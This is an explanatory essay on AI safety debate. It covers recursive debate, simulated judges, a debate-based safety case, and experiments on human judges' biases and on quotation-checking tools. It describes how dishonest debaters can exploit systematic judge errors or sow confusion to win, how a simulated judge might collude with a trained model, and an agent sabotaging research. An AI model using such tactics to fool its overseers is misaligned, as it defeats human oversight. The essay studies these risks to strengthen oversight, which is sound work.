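# Improving human judgement in AI safety debate: tools, choice of judges, and rules for blocking claims

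## What does the human judge do in an AI safety debate, and which errors matter?

AI safety debate is a method for training and overseeing AI systems. Two AI systems argue over the answer to a question, and a judge decides which one won. The verdict determines their reward, with the winner gaining what the loser loses. Over many debates, training strengthens whatever ways of arguing win. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to supervise AI systems on tasks that people cannot check for themselves.

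Debate is meant for tasks where a person can neither show an AI what to do nor reliably judge its answer alone. For a simple task, such as labelling a photograph, a person can demonstrate the right answer. Someone who could never steer a robot through a backflip can still recognise a good one, and can train the robot by rating its attempts. But a long proof or a piece of research may contain a flaw too subtle for the reader to see. A second AI could point out the flaw, but it may be wrong or lying, so the first AI needs a chance to reply, and that reply may need a reply, which leads to a debate between the two.

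In the simplest version, both debaters see the question and state their answers. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the winner under an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The debaters may give the same answer, so neither has to lie, although experimenters often assign one debater the false answer to see whether the debater with the true answer wins. After training, the system can answer questions without debating.

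Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with the question of where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska. Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer, and a judge who stopped there would choose Bali. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange ends when one debater no longer expects another statement to change the judge's mind. The debaters have followed a single line of argument rather than listing the merits of every destination. If both debaters are strong, how that line ends is evidence about all the lines they left out.

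Debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to keep a false story consistent with everything the opponent might bring up, while the opponent has to find only one inconsistency. Irving and colleagues played an informal game in which two people argued over whether a photograph showed a cat or a dog. The judge could not see the photograph, but each player could reveal one pixel of it. Suppose the honest player points to a small rectangle containing the cat's green eye, and the liar says the green is a blade of grass. The honest player can answer that grass would leave green at the top or bottom of the rectangle, so the liar needs another explanation. Irving and colleagues found it extremely difficult to lie in this game. They say that whether the claim holds for harder questions is an empirical matter.

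They also give a mathematical analogy, which treats the judge as a fast procedure H that reads a question q and the debaters' statements and returns 1 if Alice wins. In a debate of two statements, Alice can win on q exactly when ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1, which means there is some statement x for which the judge sides with Alice whatever reply y Bob makes. Longer debates add more alternations of "there is" and "for all". A judge who only checks proposed answers can settle the problems in the class NP, those whose solutions are quick to verify. With perfect debaters, the same judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, a class that includes perfect play in any board game of reasonable length.

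But in the theorem, the mathematician can choose H to suit the problem. When people judge the debate, H is whatever they decide, and only their decisions connect the formula to the truth.

### Recursive debate and the simulated judge

Most current proposals use recursive debate, which breaks a claim into subclaims and follows one disputed subclaim at a time until it reaches one that a judge can decide, called a leaf claim. Counting prime numbers is a clear example. Irving and colleagues sketch it in general form, and it is easy to add specific numbers.

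Suppose the question is how many primes lie below 1,048,576, which is 2 multiplied by itself 20 times. The true answer is 82,025. If Alice gives a different total, she must then say how many primes lie in each half of the range, and at least one of those two counts must be false. Bob names a half with a false count. Alice splits that half again, Bob again picks a false part, and after 20 rounds they disagree about whether a single number is prime. The judge does some addition along the way and checks one number at the end, whereas checking every number would take about a million such judgements.

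Debate consults people only at the leaves to limit how much human judgement it needs. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* likewise describes the promise of the original proposal as a much more efficient use of the human judge. People cannot assess the top-level claim directly, which is the problem debate is meant to solve, and asking them about every branch would take too much of their time.

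However, training uses too many debates for a person to judge each one. Irving and colleagues therefore suggested collecting human verdicts on some debates and training a model, the simulated judge, to predict them and decide most of the rest. They assumed that judging a debate is easier than taking part in one, so they expected the simulated judge to need less ability than the debaters, and therefore less data. Researchers can check the simulated judge by comparing its verdict with a person's on the same debate.

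So the debaters learn mostly from a model of people rather than from people directly. Errors can enter when a person misjudges the world or when the model mispredicts that person's judgement. The second is a real risk because, according to *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback), convincing an AI judge is often easier than solving the task.

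### What the 2025 safety case sketch requires of human input

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), written largely at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, makes explicit assumptions about both kinds of error. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. This one is a sketch because much of the evidence does not exist yet. It concerns an AI company that uses an AI agent to do AI research within the company, and the danger is that the agent sabotages the work, for example by producing false results.

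The argument is roughly as follows. Debate training brings the agent close to the best possible play. With best play, the agent gives wrong answers in only a small fraction of cases. Continuing to train the agent while it is in use keeps that fraction small. The company has arranged the setting so that a small fraction of wrong answers cannot add up to a disaster.

The human judge comes in at the second step. Buhl and colleagues compare the debate with an imaginary procedure, M, because the questions that matter have no answer key for checking the agent's answers. M would write out every possible argument and counterargument and put every path through the resulting tree to a judge. M is far too large to run, but debate is supposed to reach the same answers by following one path, much as you can learn something about which opening move was better from a single game of Go between strong players.

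If that works, the agent is as truthful as M. It remains to show that M is truthful, and this depends partly on the verdicts at the leaves. Buhl and colleagues need two things to hold there:

- human answers have bounded systematic error with respect to reality;
- the simulated judge has bounded systematic error with respect to the human answers.

An error is "bounded" if somebody can state an upper limit on it and justify that limit. The suggested way to do this for human answers is to run trial debates in areas such as mathematics where the correct verdict is known. Several acknowledged problems could undermine this evidence. People who judge well in mathematics may judge badly in areas where nobody can check their verdicts. In those areas, researchers can look for known biases, but not for ones they have never thought of. It is also unclear what level of error would be low enough.

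Their main worry about the simulated judge is that the model might misrepresent human judgement on purpose, perhaps in collusion with the system in training. A developer might address this by testing the judge model and showing that it is not capable of such deception. They say it is an open question whether a developer could still show this for a very capable judge model. Even if the rest of this argument is sound, human error can still make it fail, because a model that perfectly simulates a mistaken person will make the same mistakes.

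Buhl and colleagues expected getting good human input to be among the most challenging parts of the safety case. They thought restricting the agent to AI research should remove some moral and emotional bias, but not ordinary cognitive biases and failures of reasoning. They were "tentatively optimistic" that it could help to give people the right tools, find the right number and type of judges, and change the rules of debate so that debaters can block types of claims on which people are likely to be systematically wrong. The sketch gives these as examples in a single sentence and doesn't explain how any of them would work.

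Most of the ideas resemble earlier proposals. In 2018, Irving and colleagues worried about belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already agrees with its conclusion. They suggested taking a majority vote among several judges, giving more weight to people who judge better, improving the instructions, and offering training or practice. They added that it might be enough to know which questions people cannot confidently judge, which resembles blocking.

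### Random error and systematic error

Buhl and colleagues ask only about *systematic* error because they expect random errors to cancel out over training. Some arithmetic shows how far this is true.

If the winner of each debate receives +1, the loser receives −1, and the judge errs at random in one debate out of four, an honest debater should win about 75 of every 100 debates against a dishonest one. The honest debater then earns 0.5 per debate on average, while the dishonest one loses 0.5. Training follows the average, so these random errors slow learning but do not reverse its direction.

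Another judge might be right on three quarters of all claims and always wrong on the remaining quarter, which are all of one kind (claims about probability, say). This judge's overall accuracy is also 75%, but a debater who lies about probability scores +1 every time. A debater that can recognise such claims will learn to lie about them and tell the truth elsewhere, and further training will reinforce this. In general, if the judge errs on some kind of claim with frequency e, lying about it scores 2e − 1 per debate on average, which is positive only when e is above one half. Overall accuracy averages over all kinds of claim, so it doesn't show the difference between these two judges.

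There is little doubt that human judges err in consistent directions. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that rhetorical manipulation shifted people's verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it.

The wash-out argument also depends on the debaters having no control over how noisy the judge is. With a judge who errs one time in four, the liar loses an average of 0.5 per debate. If the liar can make the debate so confusing that the judge is effectively tossing a coin, the average loss falls to zero. The liar therefore gains from causing confusion, even though the judge never favours falsehood. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) raises the similar possibility that, when debaters play imperfectly, the losing side deliberately complicates the game to make the outcome more variable.

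The first debate experiment shows that debate can change which errors a judge makes, as well as how many. Irving and colleagues used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network that saw only six pixels of each image. Given six random pixels, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time, and its mistakes were spread somewhat randomly over the digits. Then two debaters, one honest and one lying, each stated a digit in advance and took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. Before every move, they tried out thousands of continuations against the judge. The honest debater won on 88.9% of the images. The lies that still succeeded were concentrated on 8 and 9, and it was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9.

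Irving and colleagues trace this to a rule of the game. Debaters could reveal only pixels that contained ink, so an honest debater could not show the blank spot where an 8 would have had a stroke. Debate removed most of the errors, but the lies that still worked were concentrated where the judge had a consistent weakness and the rules left the honest debater without a reply. The judge was a neural network and the task was tiny, but this is the pattern to worry about with human judges.

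### Why a low error rate is not enough

Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026), in *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols*, argue that how often a judge is right is the wrong thing to measure. Judge hacking means winning a debate by exploiting the judge's errors instead of by being right. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* had earlier mentioned a debater that finds a "bug" in the human judge much as it might find one in the software. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, credit Voudouris, Witte and Akata with adding that systematic judge errors could let dishonest debaters win, and that the important measure is the judge's worst performance on the claims an adversary can reach, not the average over claims in general.

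Suppose a judge is wrong on 1% of claims, which would be an excellent record, and a dishonest debater can steer the debate towards any one of 300 claims. If the judge's errors on these claims are independent, the chance that the judge is right on all 300 is 0.99^300, or about 5%. There is therefore about a 95% chance that the judge is wrong on at least one, which is all the debater needs. With 69 claims, the chance is about 50%.

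A debater can win by steering the debate to a question the judge gets wrong. In the primes example, suppose the judge is right about every number below 1,048,576 except 91, which the judge firmly believes is prime. (Bob could show that 91 is 7 times 13, so 91 stands in here for a number on which no argument moves the judge.) Alice claims there are 82,026 primes, one too many, and at every split she includes the extra prime in the count for the part containing 91. Her other counts are all true. Even if Bob plays perfectly and follows the false count at each split, he reaches 91 after 20 rounds, and the judge sides with Alice. If Alice instead gives the true total, Bob can challenge the true count for the part containing 91 at each split, reach 91, and win.

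Training would therefore push towards 82,026, the best answer in this game. The imaginary procedure M would also return 82,026, since it too adds up the judge's verdicts at the leaves. An error on one leaf in a million has made the top-level answer wrong every time. Both debaters found the flaw, which distinguishes judge hacking from the better-known problem of obfuscated arguments, in which a false argument survives because finding the mistake would take the debaters too much computation.

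The digit experiment gives a measured example of the same effect. For each image, Irving and colleagues ran a separate game for each of the nine possible lies and counted the image as a win for the liar if any of them succeeded. The liar won 11.1% of the images. If only one of the nine lies worked on each of those images, the judge was wrong in 1.2% of the games, and the liar's win rate was higher because it could choose the lie that worked.

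The 95% figure should not be taken as an estimate for real debates, since it depends on two assumptions that may well fail. The first is that the judge's errors on the 300 claims are independent. If the claims are similar, the judge may get them all right or all wrong together, and in the extreme case the chance of finding a misjudged claim falls back to 1%. The second is that the liar can steer the debate to any of those claims. This is true for a prime count, where the liar can put the falsehood anywhere. But a claim about whether an experiment was sound may break down in only a few natural ways, and a judge might notice a debater who keeps steering the argument in an odd direction. Nobody has a good count of how many leaf claims a capable debater could reach from an ordinary research question.

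A dishonest debater may not know in advance which claims the judge gets wrong, but training can lead it to exploit those mistakes anyway. If it tries many lines of argument over many debates and gets a reward whenever one works, it will drift towards them without any prior knowledge of human psychology and without anyone intending it.

Buhl and colleagues' safety case can tolerate a small fraction of wrong answers from the agent, because they assume a setting in which it takes many bad actions to do serious harm. But a small fraction of misjudged leaf claims does not guarantee a small fraction of wrong answers. If debaters can lead many questions back to the same few misjudged claims, a judge who errs on 1% of leaf claims could approve wrong answers to a large share of questions. Their requirement of bounded error therefore has to hold on the claims that trained debaters will bring to the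 judge, which will differ from a random sample of claims in the subject.

It also makes the requirement hard to verify. To hold the chance of an exploitable mistake among 300 independent claims to 5%, the judge's error rate would have to be about 0.017%, or one claim in 5,850. To establish such a rate with 95% confidence, an experimenter would need to see roughly 17,500 judgements in a row without a mistake. The experiments with human judges are far too small for this, and most were not meant to establish such a rate. Carro and colleagues, who analysed 507 human decisions, note that their debaters argued fixed, assigned statements, so the results concern only average-case robustness. Debaters who could choose what to argue would test the same judges harder.

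## Where do human judges of debates go wrong?

In their 2018 theory of debate, Irving and colleagues modelled judges as limited but free of error, and left the question of how real people would judge to later experiments.

*AI alignment is a human problem* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, 2026) lists five weak points in human supervision of AI. People's judgement is biased and shifts with context. Their values differ and conflict. They have too little attention for the amount of material. They are poor at working out what would have happened otherwise, and they cannot verify answers that need expertise they lack. The list is meant to cover every stage of training and oversight, and conflicting values matter less to a judge deciding a question of fact. The way the debaters present the case, the judge's own prior beliefs, a shortage of attention, or the subject matter can mislead such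 a judge. Most of the experiments concern presentation and prior belief.

### How the debaters present the case

Liu and colleagues tested whether a debater's style could change a judge's verdict. They used four short mysteries with known solutions. In each, one AI debater accused the culprit, and another accused the innocent person whom readers of a mystery website had suspected most. Each side described the scene, argued its case and rebutted the other's. Both debaters had the full story and had to stick to its facts, while the judge read only the debate.

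Liu and colleagues then rewrote one side's argument and rebuttal in one of four ways, each aimed at a known bias:

- **Anchoring:** the debater keeps returning to the facts it stated first, because people tend to hold on to the first information they get.
- **Fallacies:** the debater relies on a flawed form of reasoning that the judge may not notice, such as treating one event as the cause of another because it came earlier.
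- **Jargon:** the debater uses legal or forensic terms that add nothing to the argument.
- **Length:** the debater uses more words than it needs, and adds a further supporting reason.

Each of the four stories had one untreated debate and 16 treated ones (four treatments, on either side, in two versions), for a total of 68 debates. Liu and colleagues recruited 400 people online to judge one debate each and paid a 50-cent bonus for picking the side that accused the culprit. They excluded 31 people who read implausibly fast or could not say what had happened in the story, which left 369.

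Both sides got the treatments, so we can tell whether a treatment attracts votes or confuses judges. Suppose judges pick the culprit 60% of the time in untreated debates, but only 50% of the time when the liar uses jargon. Jargon may attract votes, or it may make the debate so hard to follow that people guess. When the honest side uses the jargon instead, accuracy should rise to about 70% if jargon attracts votes. If it confuses people, accuracy should drop to 50% again. Confusion helps only a debater who would otherwise lose, but if jargon attracts votes, every debater has a reason to use it, honest or not.

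The treatments did attract votes. Side A, which always spoke first, won 66.9% of the verdicts when it had the treatment and 49.7% when side B had it. Half of that gap, 8.6 points, is the shift towards the treated side (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2, p = .002). The estimated shift was 7.1 points for fallacies, 7.2 for jargon, 9.2 for anchoring and 11.1 for length. With only about 75 people per treatment, none of these was statistically significant alone, and the data are too limited to tell which treatment works best.

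Side A won 70.8% of the verdicts in the untreated debates, which is more than it won with a treatment and fits badly with the other results. Taken at face value, this means the treatments helped side B and did nothing for side A. But only 72 people judged an untreated debate, so the margin of error is about 10 points either way, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

A shift of 8.6 points may sound small, but being right had even less effect. The reported counts imply that the treated side won 58.6% of the treated debates, while the side accusing the culprit won only 51.5% of all debates. If a win scores +1 and a loss −1, the treatment was worth about 0.17 per debate and the truth about 0.03. Training on these verdicts would mostly have taught style. (The stories were hard, since the liar always got to accuse the most suspicious-looking innocent person, so 51.5% is not a fair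 estimate of how well people judge debates in general.)

The 8.6-point estimate may be too high for ordinary jargon or padding, because Liu and colleagues tested only treatments that had already worked on AI models. They showed each treated debate to six models and kept it only if at least one switched to the treated side and none switched away. Otherwise they generated a new version. I would not discount the estimate much for safety purposes, because debate training also keeps whatever persuades the judge, over far more attempts.

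The design also limited what the opponent could do. Liu and colleagues rewrote one side's turns but left the other side's unchanged, so no debater could point out a fallacy or say that an impressive term meant nothing. They write that style can influence a verdict even when the other side can respond, but in their experiment the other side could not respond to the style. An alert opponent might undo much of the effect, or might copy the trick, in which case the two effects could cancel out. The debaters were also following instructions, so the experiment does not show whether training would lead them to use such tricks unprompted. And since each person judged only one debate, it can't show whether judges get better with practice.

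### Did the judges notice?

Judges mostly did not notice the treatment. After the verdict, Liu and colleagues asked them whether either side had argued in a biased way. In treated debates, 55% of judges said they had noticed some bias, but so did 49% of judges in untreated debates, which had none. Only 30% of judges of treated debates could name the treated side, and 11% could name the treatment.

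Judges who correctly named the treated side had voted for it less often than the others (48% against 63%, p = .014). This may not show that noticing a trick protects people from it, because the question came after the verdict and people who have just voted against a side may be readier to call it biased. Judges who named the treated side were also about as accurate as the others, finding the culprit 52% of the time against 51%. The treated side was telling the truth in about half the debates, so a judge who marks it down for its style will reject a true case about as often as a false one.

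Even judges who rated their confidence at 6 or 7 out of 7 were right less than half the time. In debates about science and technology, however, Carro and colleagues found that highly confident verdicts were more reliable. Perhaps high confidence suggests a correct verdict on ordinary questions but an incorrect one on puzzles written to mislead.

Liu and colleagues also report a large effect of speaking order. Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. This result is weaker than it looks, because the truthful side always spoke first in two of the stories and always second in the other two. The first two may simply have been easier for people to judge. Among the judges who explained their verdicts, accuracy ranged from 72% on one story to 29% on another, and with only four stories, we can't separate the effect of order from that of difficulty.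 The main result doesn't have this problem, because both sides of every story received every treatment.

### What the judge already believes

The judges of the detective debates had no particular reason to expect either side to be right, but someone who oversees a capable AI usually has reason to expect the AI to be right, because it usually is. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) studied how this expectation affects people checking the AI's answers. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for and favour information that fits what one already believes.

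They first reanalysed an experiment that Bowman and colleagues published in 2022. People who could question a language model had answered difficult questions better than either people or the model alone, and Bowman and colleagues thought that cross-examining the model had helped. But on the questions that tested factual knowledge, longer conversations tended to end in worse answers. Conversations averaged 4.5 turns when the final answer was correct and 5.6 when it was wrong, and accuracy was highest when people didn't talk to the model at all.

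Recchia and colleagues suspect that many people used a simpler strategy, answering the question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise accepting what the model said. This strategy stops providing oversight once the model knows more than the person about everything. The evidence that people used this strategy is only suggestive, since hard questions would produce both longer conversations and more mistakes. The pattern was also absent from the other set of questions, about long stories that participants had no time to read in full.

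Recchia and colleagues report a preliminary experiment in which 192 participants each answered four questions that most people could not answer from memory, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine, and Lojban, an invented language. The model's own answer was right on three of the four. Participants who questioned the model freely reached 69% accuracy, below the 75% they would have got by copying its answers. Others first read the model's arguments for both possible answers, a sort of one-turn debate, and reached 73%, which was no significant improvement overall. This second group did do better on the questions where the model was wrong, and they moved less towards its answer in general. Seeing both sides seems to have made people more sceptical of the model, which improves accuracy when it is wrong but reduces accuracy when it is right.

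The main experiment gave people much more time. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers in the UK, who each worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, participants gave a probability for each of two answers. They then read an answer written by GPT-4, knowing that GPT-4's answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and revised their probabilities. They spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without AI, before giving a final probability. Half of the participants also received six AI-written questions to guide their research.

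The guidance did not improve final accuracy, which was 73% with it and 74% without it (p = .19). GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions, so after around 16 hours of research per person, both groups did about as well as if they had copied all of GPT-4's answers. Specialists who reviewed the guidance for the questions GPT-4 got wrong thought only 39% of the suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

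More worryingly, participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer when they read it, and more confident again after their research, even when the answer was wrong. The first increase is reasonable, since anyone who knows nothing about a question should move towards a source that is usually right. The second is harder to defend, because useful research should turn up evidence against a wrong answer at least a little more often than evidence for it, so confidence in the wrong answers should have fallen on average. This may be because many participants, by their own account, took their failure to find anything that contradicted the AI as a sign that it was right, although they often had neither the time nor the background to find such evidence.

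Still, the experiment cannot show how much of this came from knowing the AI's answer, because both groups saw it before they did any research. A third group that researched the questions without seeing the answer would have separated confirmation bias from the difficulty of finding good evidence about surgery or the law in 20 minutes.

Recchia and colleagues did not test multi-turn debate, and nobody argued against the AI while their participants did their research. Their result still matters for debate because a judge may know or guess which answer the AI favours. They call this "implicit consultancy", since a single adviser influences the judge even if no consultation takes place. If the question is whether a powerful model is telling the truth when it claims to be aligned, the judge already knows the model's answer and may work for a company that would like the claim to be true.

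A debate can hide the AI's own answer from the judge by randomly assigning the two sides to copies of the same model. This is harder when Alice asserts a claim and Bob attacks it, because the judge can see which answer the system gave. Whether the judge can see the AI's answer also affects which baseline makes a test fair. In ordinary consultancy, the AI argues for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always defers to it scores 50%. If the AI argues for the answer it believes, the same judge scores 75% or more. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges, using any oversight method, beat this higher baseline with a frontier model as the adviser.

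More encouragingly, other experiments found that debate can move judges away from false beliefs they already hold. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) left this question open because its judges started with no strong opinion. Carro and colleagues recruited judges so that about half began with a false general belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it (p = .028), while consultancy brought no improvement. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman et al. (2025) found that debate raised accuracy by up to 15.2 percentage points on claims about COVID-19 among judges with mainstream beliefs, but by only 4.7 points among sceptical judges who had started out wrong.

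### Limited attention

There is less direct evidence about lapses of attention. A debater who can choose where to put a flaw can make the resulting errors systematic rather than random, by putting the flaw where people stop reading carefully, perhaps late in a dull calculation.

Some people rush through even a short debate. Liu and colleagues set a minimum reading time of only 61 to 83 seconds for the whole debate and still had to exclude 29 of their 400 participants for reading too fast. A developer who pays for many verdicts would need similar checks.

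*Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, describes how people who audit AI systems find it hard to stay alert for rare problems when nearly everything they see is fine. Judges of debates could have the same difficulty, and it would get worse as the AI's behaviour improved.

### The subject matter

Buhl and colleagues think that judges of AI research avoid some emotional bias but still make errors of reasoning, and the detective debates give this view some support. Judges who relied on a suspect's demeanour or suspicious behaviour were right only 29% of the time, and judges of a question about a training run have no suspect to assess. But the four treatments did not depend on sympathy or outrage. Jargon and length should work at least as well in a technical debate, where fewer judges can tell an empty term from a useful one. Wishful thinking can also affect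 judges of AI research if they want their employer's model to be safe.

Some reasoning errors come from the questions themselves. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue that alignment research contains many "fuzzy" tasks, which have no clear criteria for success and which humans judge in systematically flawed ways. One example is deciding how much an experiment on one model reveals about whether a different, newer model is scheming. Experts may well disagree about the answer, and a safety assessment could depend on it.

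This poses a difficulty for recursive debate. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* says that splitting a claim is still useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but it is an open question whether the parts are easier to judge in alignment research. If they aren't, the debate may end at a leaf claim that is as hard to judge as the original claim.

### What could a tool, a different judge or a different rule fix?

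The table lists the remedies that seem most likely to reach each cause of error. Most of them are untested in debate.

| Cause of error | Tool | Different judge | Different rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presentation | Rewrite both cases in the same plain style | Little sign that it helps | Limit length; let the opponent answer the trick |
| Prior belief | Show the case for both answers | Choose people with different starting beliefs | Hide which answer the AI favours |
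| Limited attention | Point to the passage in dispute | Use people with more time and fewer cases | Narrow the dispute to one small claim |
| Subject matter | Supply evidence, where it exists | Use experts, where they agree | Keep the claim away from the judge |

The detective debates suggest that warning judges that one side is using a presentation trick would not be enough, since judges who identified the treated side were no more accurate than the rest. A tool that rewrote both cases in the same style would remove the jargon without making the judge suspicious of whoever had used it. But it could also remove an important qualification, and debaters would learn to write for the rewriting model.

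Liu and colleagues suggest giving judges checklists like those researchers have proposed for courtroom judges. They found that people who based their verdict on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, against 46% for everyone else. A checklist could direct judges to that evidence, but the benefit of relying on it depended on the story. In the necklace mystery, where heel marks in a carpet pointed to the culprit, judges who relied on physical evidence were right 85% of the time, against 25% for the others. In the story of a missing quarterback, they were right less often than the others (63% against 76%). Relying on physical evidence also didn't stop judges from favouring the treated debater, whom 69% of them sided with.

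Choosing different judges looks less promising against tricks of style. Liu and colleagues' participants were no more accurate if they had experience of debating or judging debates, and familiarity with the particular bias did not affect whether they fell for it. Participants rated their own experience, so trained judges might still do better. Rules could do more. A word limit deals with length directly, and a rule that gives the opponent the last word on any new argument would at least let the opponent name a fallacy. AISI's agenda lists ambiguous wording among the ways dishonest debaters have won. This also calls for a rule, because the judge may not realise that a word has changed its meaning.

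The simplest way to limit the influence of a judge's prior belief is to withhold the AI's answer for as long as possible. If the judge is bound to know the answer, showing arguments for both answers is the best-supported tool so far, although the evidence comes from an exploratory analysis of the cases where the AI was wrong. Using judges with different beliefs could also help, because they would be less likely to err in the same direction.

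Recursive debate asks the judge about one small claim. This saves the judge's attention only if the judge can understand the claim without reading the whole history of the debate.

Errors caused by the subject matter are the hardest to fix. A search tool does not help if no source settles the question, and experts cannot correct a layperson's error if they share it. The remaining option is a rule that stops the judge's answer from deciding the debate. Someone has to know which claims people get wrong to use such a rule, and on the fuzziest questions the developers may not know. A debater might learn this after enough training against human verdicts, but it would then also have learned which false claims it could get past the judge.

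## Which tools help a judge, and when do they hurt?

The easiest way to lie in a debate is to invent a fact. A judge who cannot see the evidence cannot tell it from a real one, and the honest debater can only deny it. The best-known experiments with human judges addressed this by marking which quotations from a hidden source were genuine. Judges could also question the debaters, look up facts, get help from another AI, or take more time. Each tool targets a different error.

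### Checked quotations

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, researchers at New York University tested quotations with human debaters, many from the university's debate team. The judges had a question about a science-fiction story and two possible answers, but not the story itself. The debaters had the whole story, about 28,000 characters long, and each defended one answer. They could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 of quotation, which the software highlighted so the judge could tell the words came from the story. In the consultancy comparison, a single person defended one answer and had twice as much space.

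Judges were right in 84% of the 154 debates and 74% of the 96 consultancies (p = .04). Debate's advantage disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, and judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 was bad at finding evidence. In debates, 35% of what it quoted repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for people.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got better results from AI debaters. They had GPT-4-Turbo write 16 versions of each argument and used another copy to select the most persuasive. A program checked every quotation against the story, and they told judges to trust only the verified ones. On 47 questions, 21 human judges were right 88% of the time in debates and 78% in consultancies. People who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time. Both experiments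 are old, and current models would argue far better for either side.

Much of the benefit seems to come from the quotations rather than the arguments. Khan and colleagues also tested an AI judge on three versions of the debate. The judge was least accurate when the debaters could argue but not quote, more accurate when they could do both, and most accurate when they could only quote.

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) had already found something similar with people in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*. They gave 194 online workers 90 seconds to answer a question about a story of about 5,000 words. Sometimes the workers had only the story, sometimes they also had quotations that writers chose to support each answer, and sometimes they had the writers' arguments as well. The quotations improved accuracy, but adding the arguments did not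 improve it further.

One possible reason was that neither writer had answered the other. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) therefore added a round of counter-arguments, kept only the better half of the judges from a pilot, and allowed them up to five minutes. These judges answered 74.8% of the questions correctly when they had only the story and quotations, and 72.2% when they also had the arguments and counter-arguments. The difference was not statistically significant, and the results give no sign that debate helped.

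These null results are more consistent with the later successes than they seem. Parrish and colleagues' judges could open the story, and even those who saw no arguments had quotations chosen by both sides. A judge in a consultancy gets only one side's quotations. The New York consultants revealed more of the story than the debaters did (5.8% against 3.5%), yet their judges did worse. A lying consultant quotes whatever suits the lie, and nobody produces the passage that contradicts it. So an opponent may help most by choosing different evidence.

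Khan and colleagues went through all 161 wrong verdicts among the 953 in their final test. Judges had erred in 22% of consultancies and 12% of debates. In 74% of the failed consultancies, the judge could not get the key evidence out of a consultant who was defending the wrong answer. In 67% of the failed debates, the honest debater chose poor quotations, and in 25% the judge misread the debate or overlooked key evidence. (A verdict could have several causes, so these percentages overlap.)

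Stronger debaters would choose better quotations, but they could do much less about the 26% of failed debates in which the right answer was hard to demonstrate by quoting, or the 14% in which it required large inferences or guesses beyond the text. Together, these make up 3% to 5% of all debates, depending on how far the two groups overlap. That share is small, but the experimenters chose the questions, so debaters could not steer towards such claims.

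Quotations cannot show that something is missing from a text, as an example from Parrish and colleagues' data illustrates. The question is what an alien ship is mainly concerned with, and the wrong answer is that it wants to deliver its passengers unharmed to bounty hunters. The honest side points out that the story never mentions bounty hunters, which is decisive, but it has no line to quote as proof. The dishonest side can quote a real line in which the ship mentions its "masters" and suggest that these are probably bounty hunters.

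The quotation in that argument is genuine, but the interpretation is false. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) raises this as a general problem for oversight, because a judge may verify the right statement and still accept an interpretation that a debater has chosen strategically. A quotation checker does not prevent this, and it may help the liar if trusting the quotation leads the judge to trust the argument around it.

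Khan and colleagues expected other subjects to need other forms of evidence, such as simulators for mathematics or experimental data for physics. In AI research, debaters could quote code and experiment logs. This would stop a debater from inventing a result, but a judge could not tell from the logs whether the result would hold for a different model.

### Questions to the debaters

Khan and colleagues found that human judges were exactly as accurate when they could comment or ask questions after each round of a debate as when they only read the finished transcript. AI judges did slightly worse in the debates with questions. The result for human judges surprised the researchers, since a judge who can ask questions can direct the debate to whatever seems most uncertain. One would also expect questions to help when a debater leaves something out.

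The opposing debater may already be raising the points a judge would ask about. A debater who has read the story knows which passage the other side is avoiding, while the judge has to guess. The honest debater left a question from the judge unaddressed in only 5% of the failed debates.

In consultancy, nobody else will expose an omission, so the judge's questions matter more, but they are a weak defence against a skilled liar. In the New York experiment, judges were right only 60% of the time when the consultant was a dishonest person. They did better with a dishonest GPT-4 (87%) than with an honest one (74%), perhaps because they caught it in clumsy lies. A judge who asks for contrary evidence and gets none cannot tell whether none exists or the consultant is hiding it.

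Judges in these experiments received no training in what to ask. Which questions work best, and whether people tend to ask the most informative ones, are still open problems in AISI's research agenda.

### Looking up facts

A judge who can check facts independently doesn't have to trust either debater. In theory, a few checks could be enough. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that, for any problem debate can settle, the judge need only inspect a number of points in the transcript that grows with the logarithm of the problem's size. Squaring the size of the problem would roughly double the number of checks. However, the theorem assumes an ideal judge who inspects the right points and draws the right conclusion from each.

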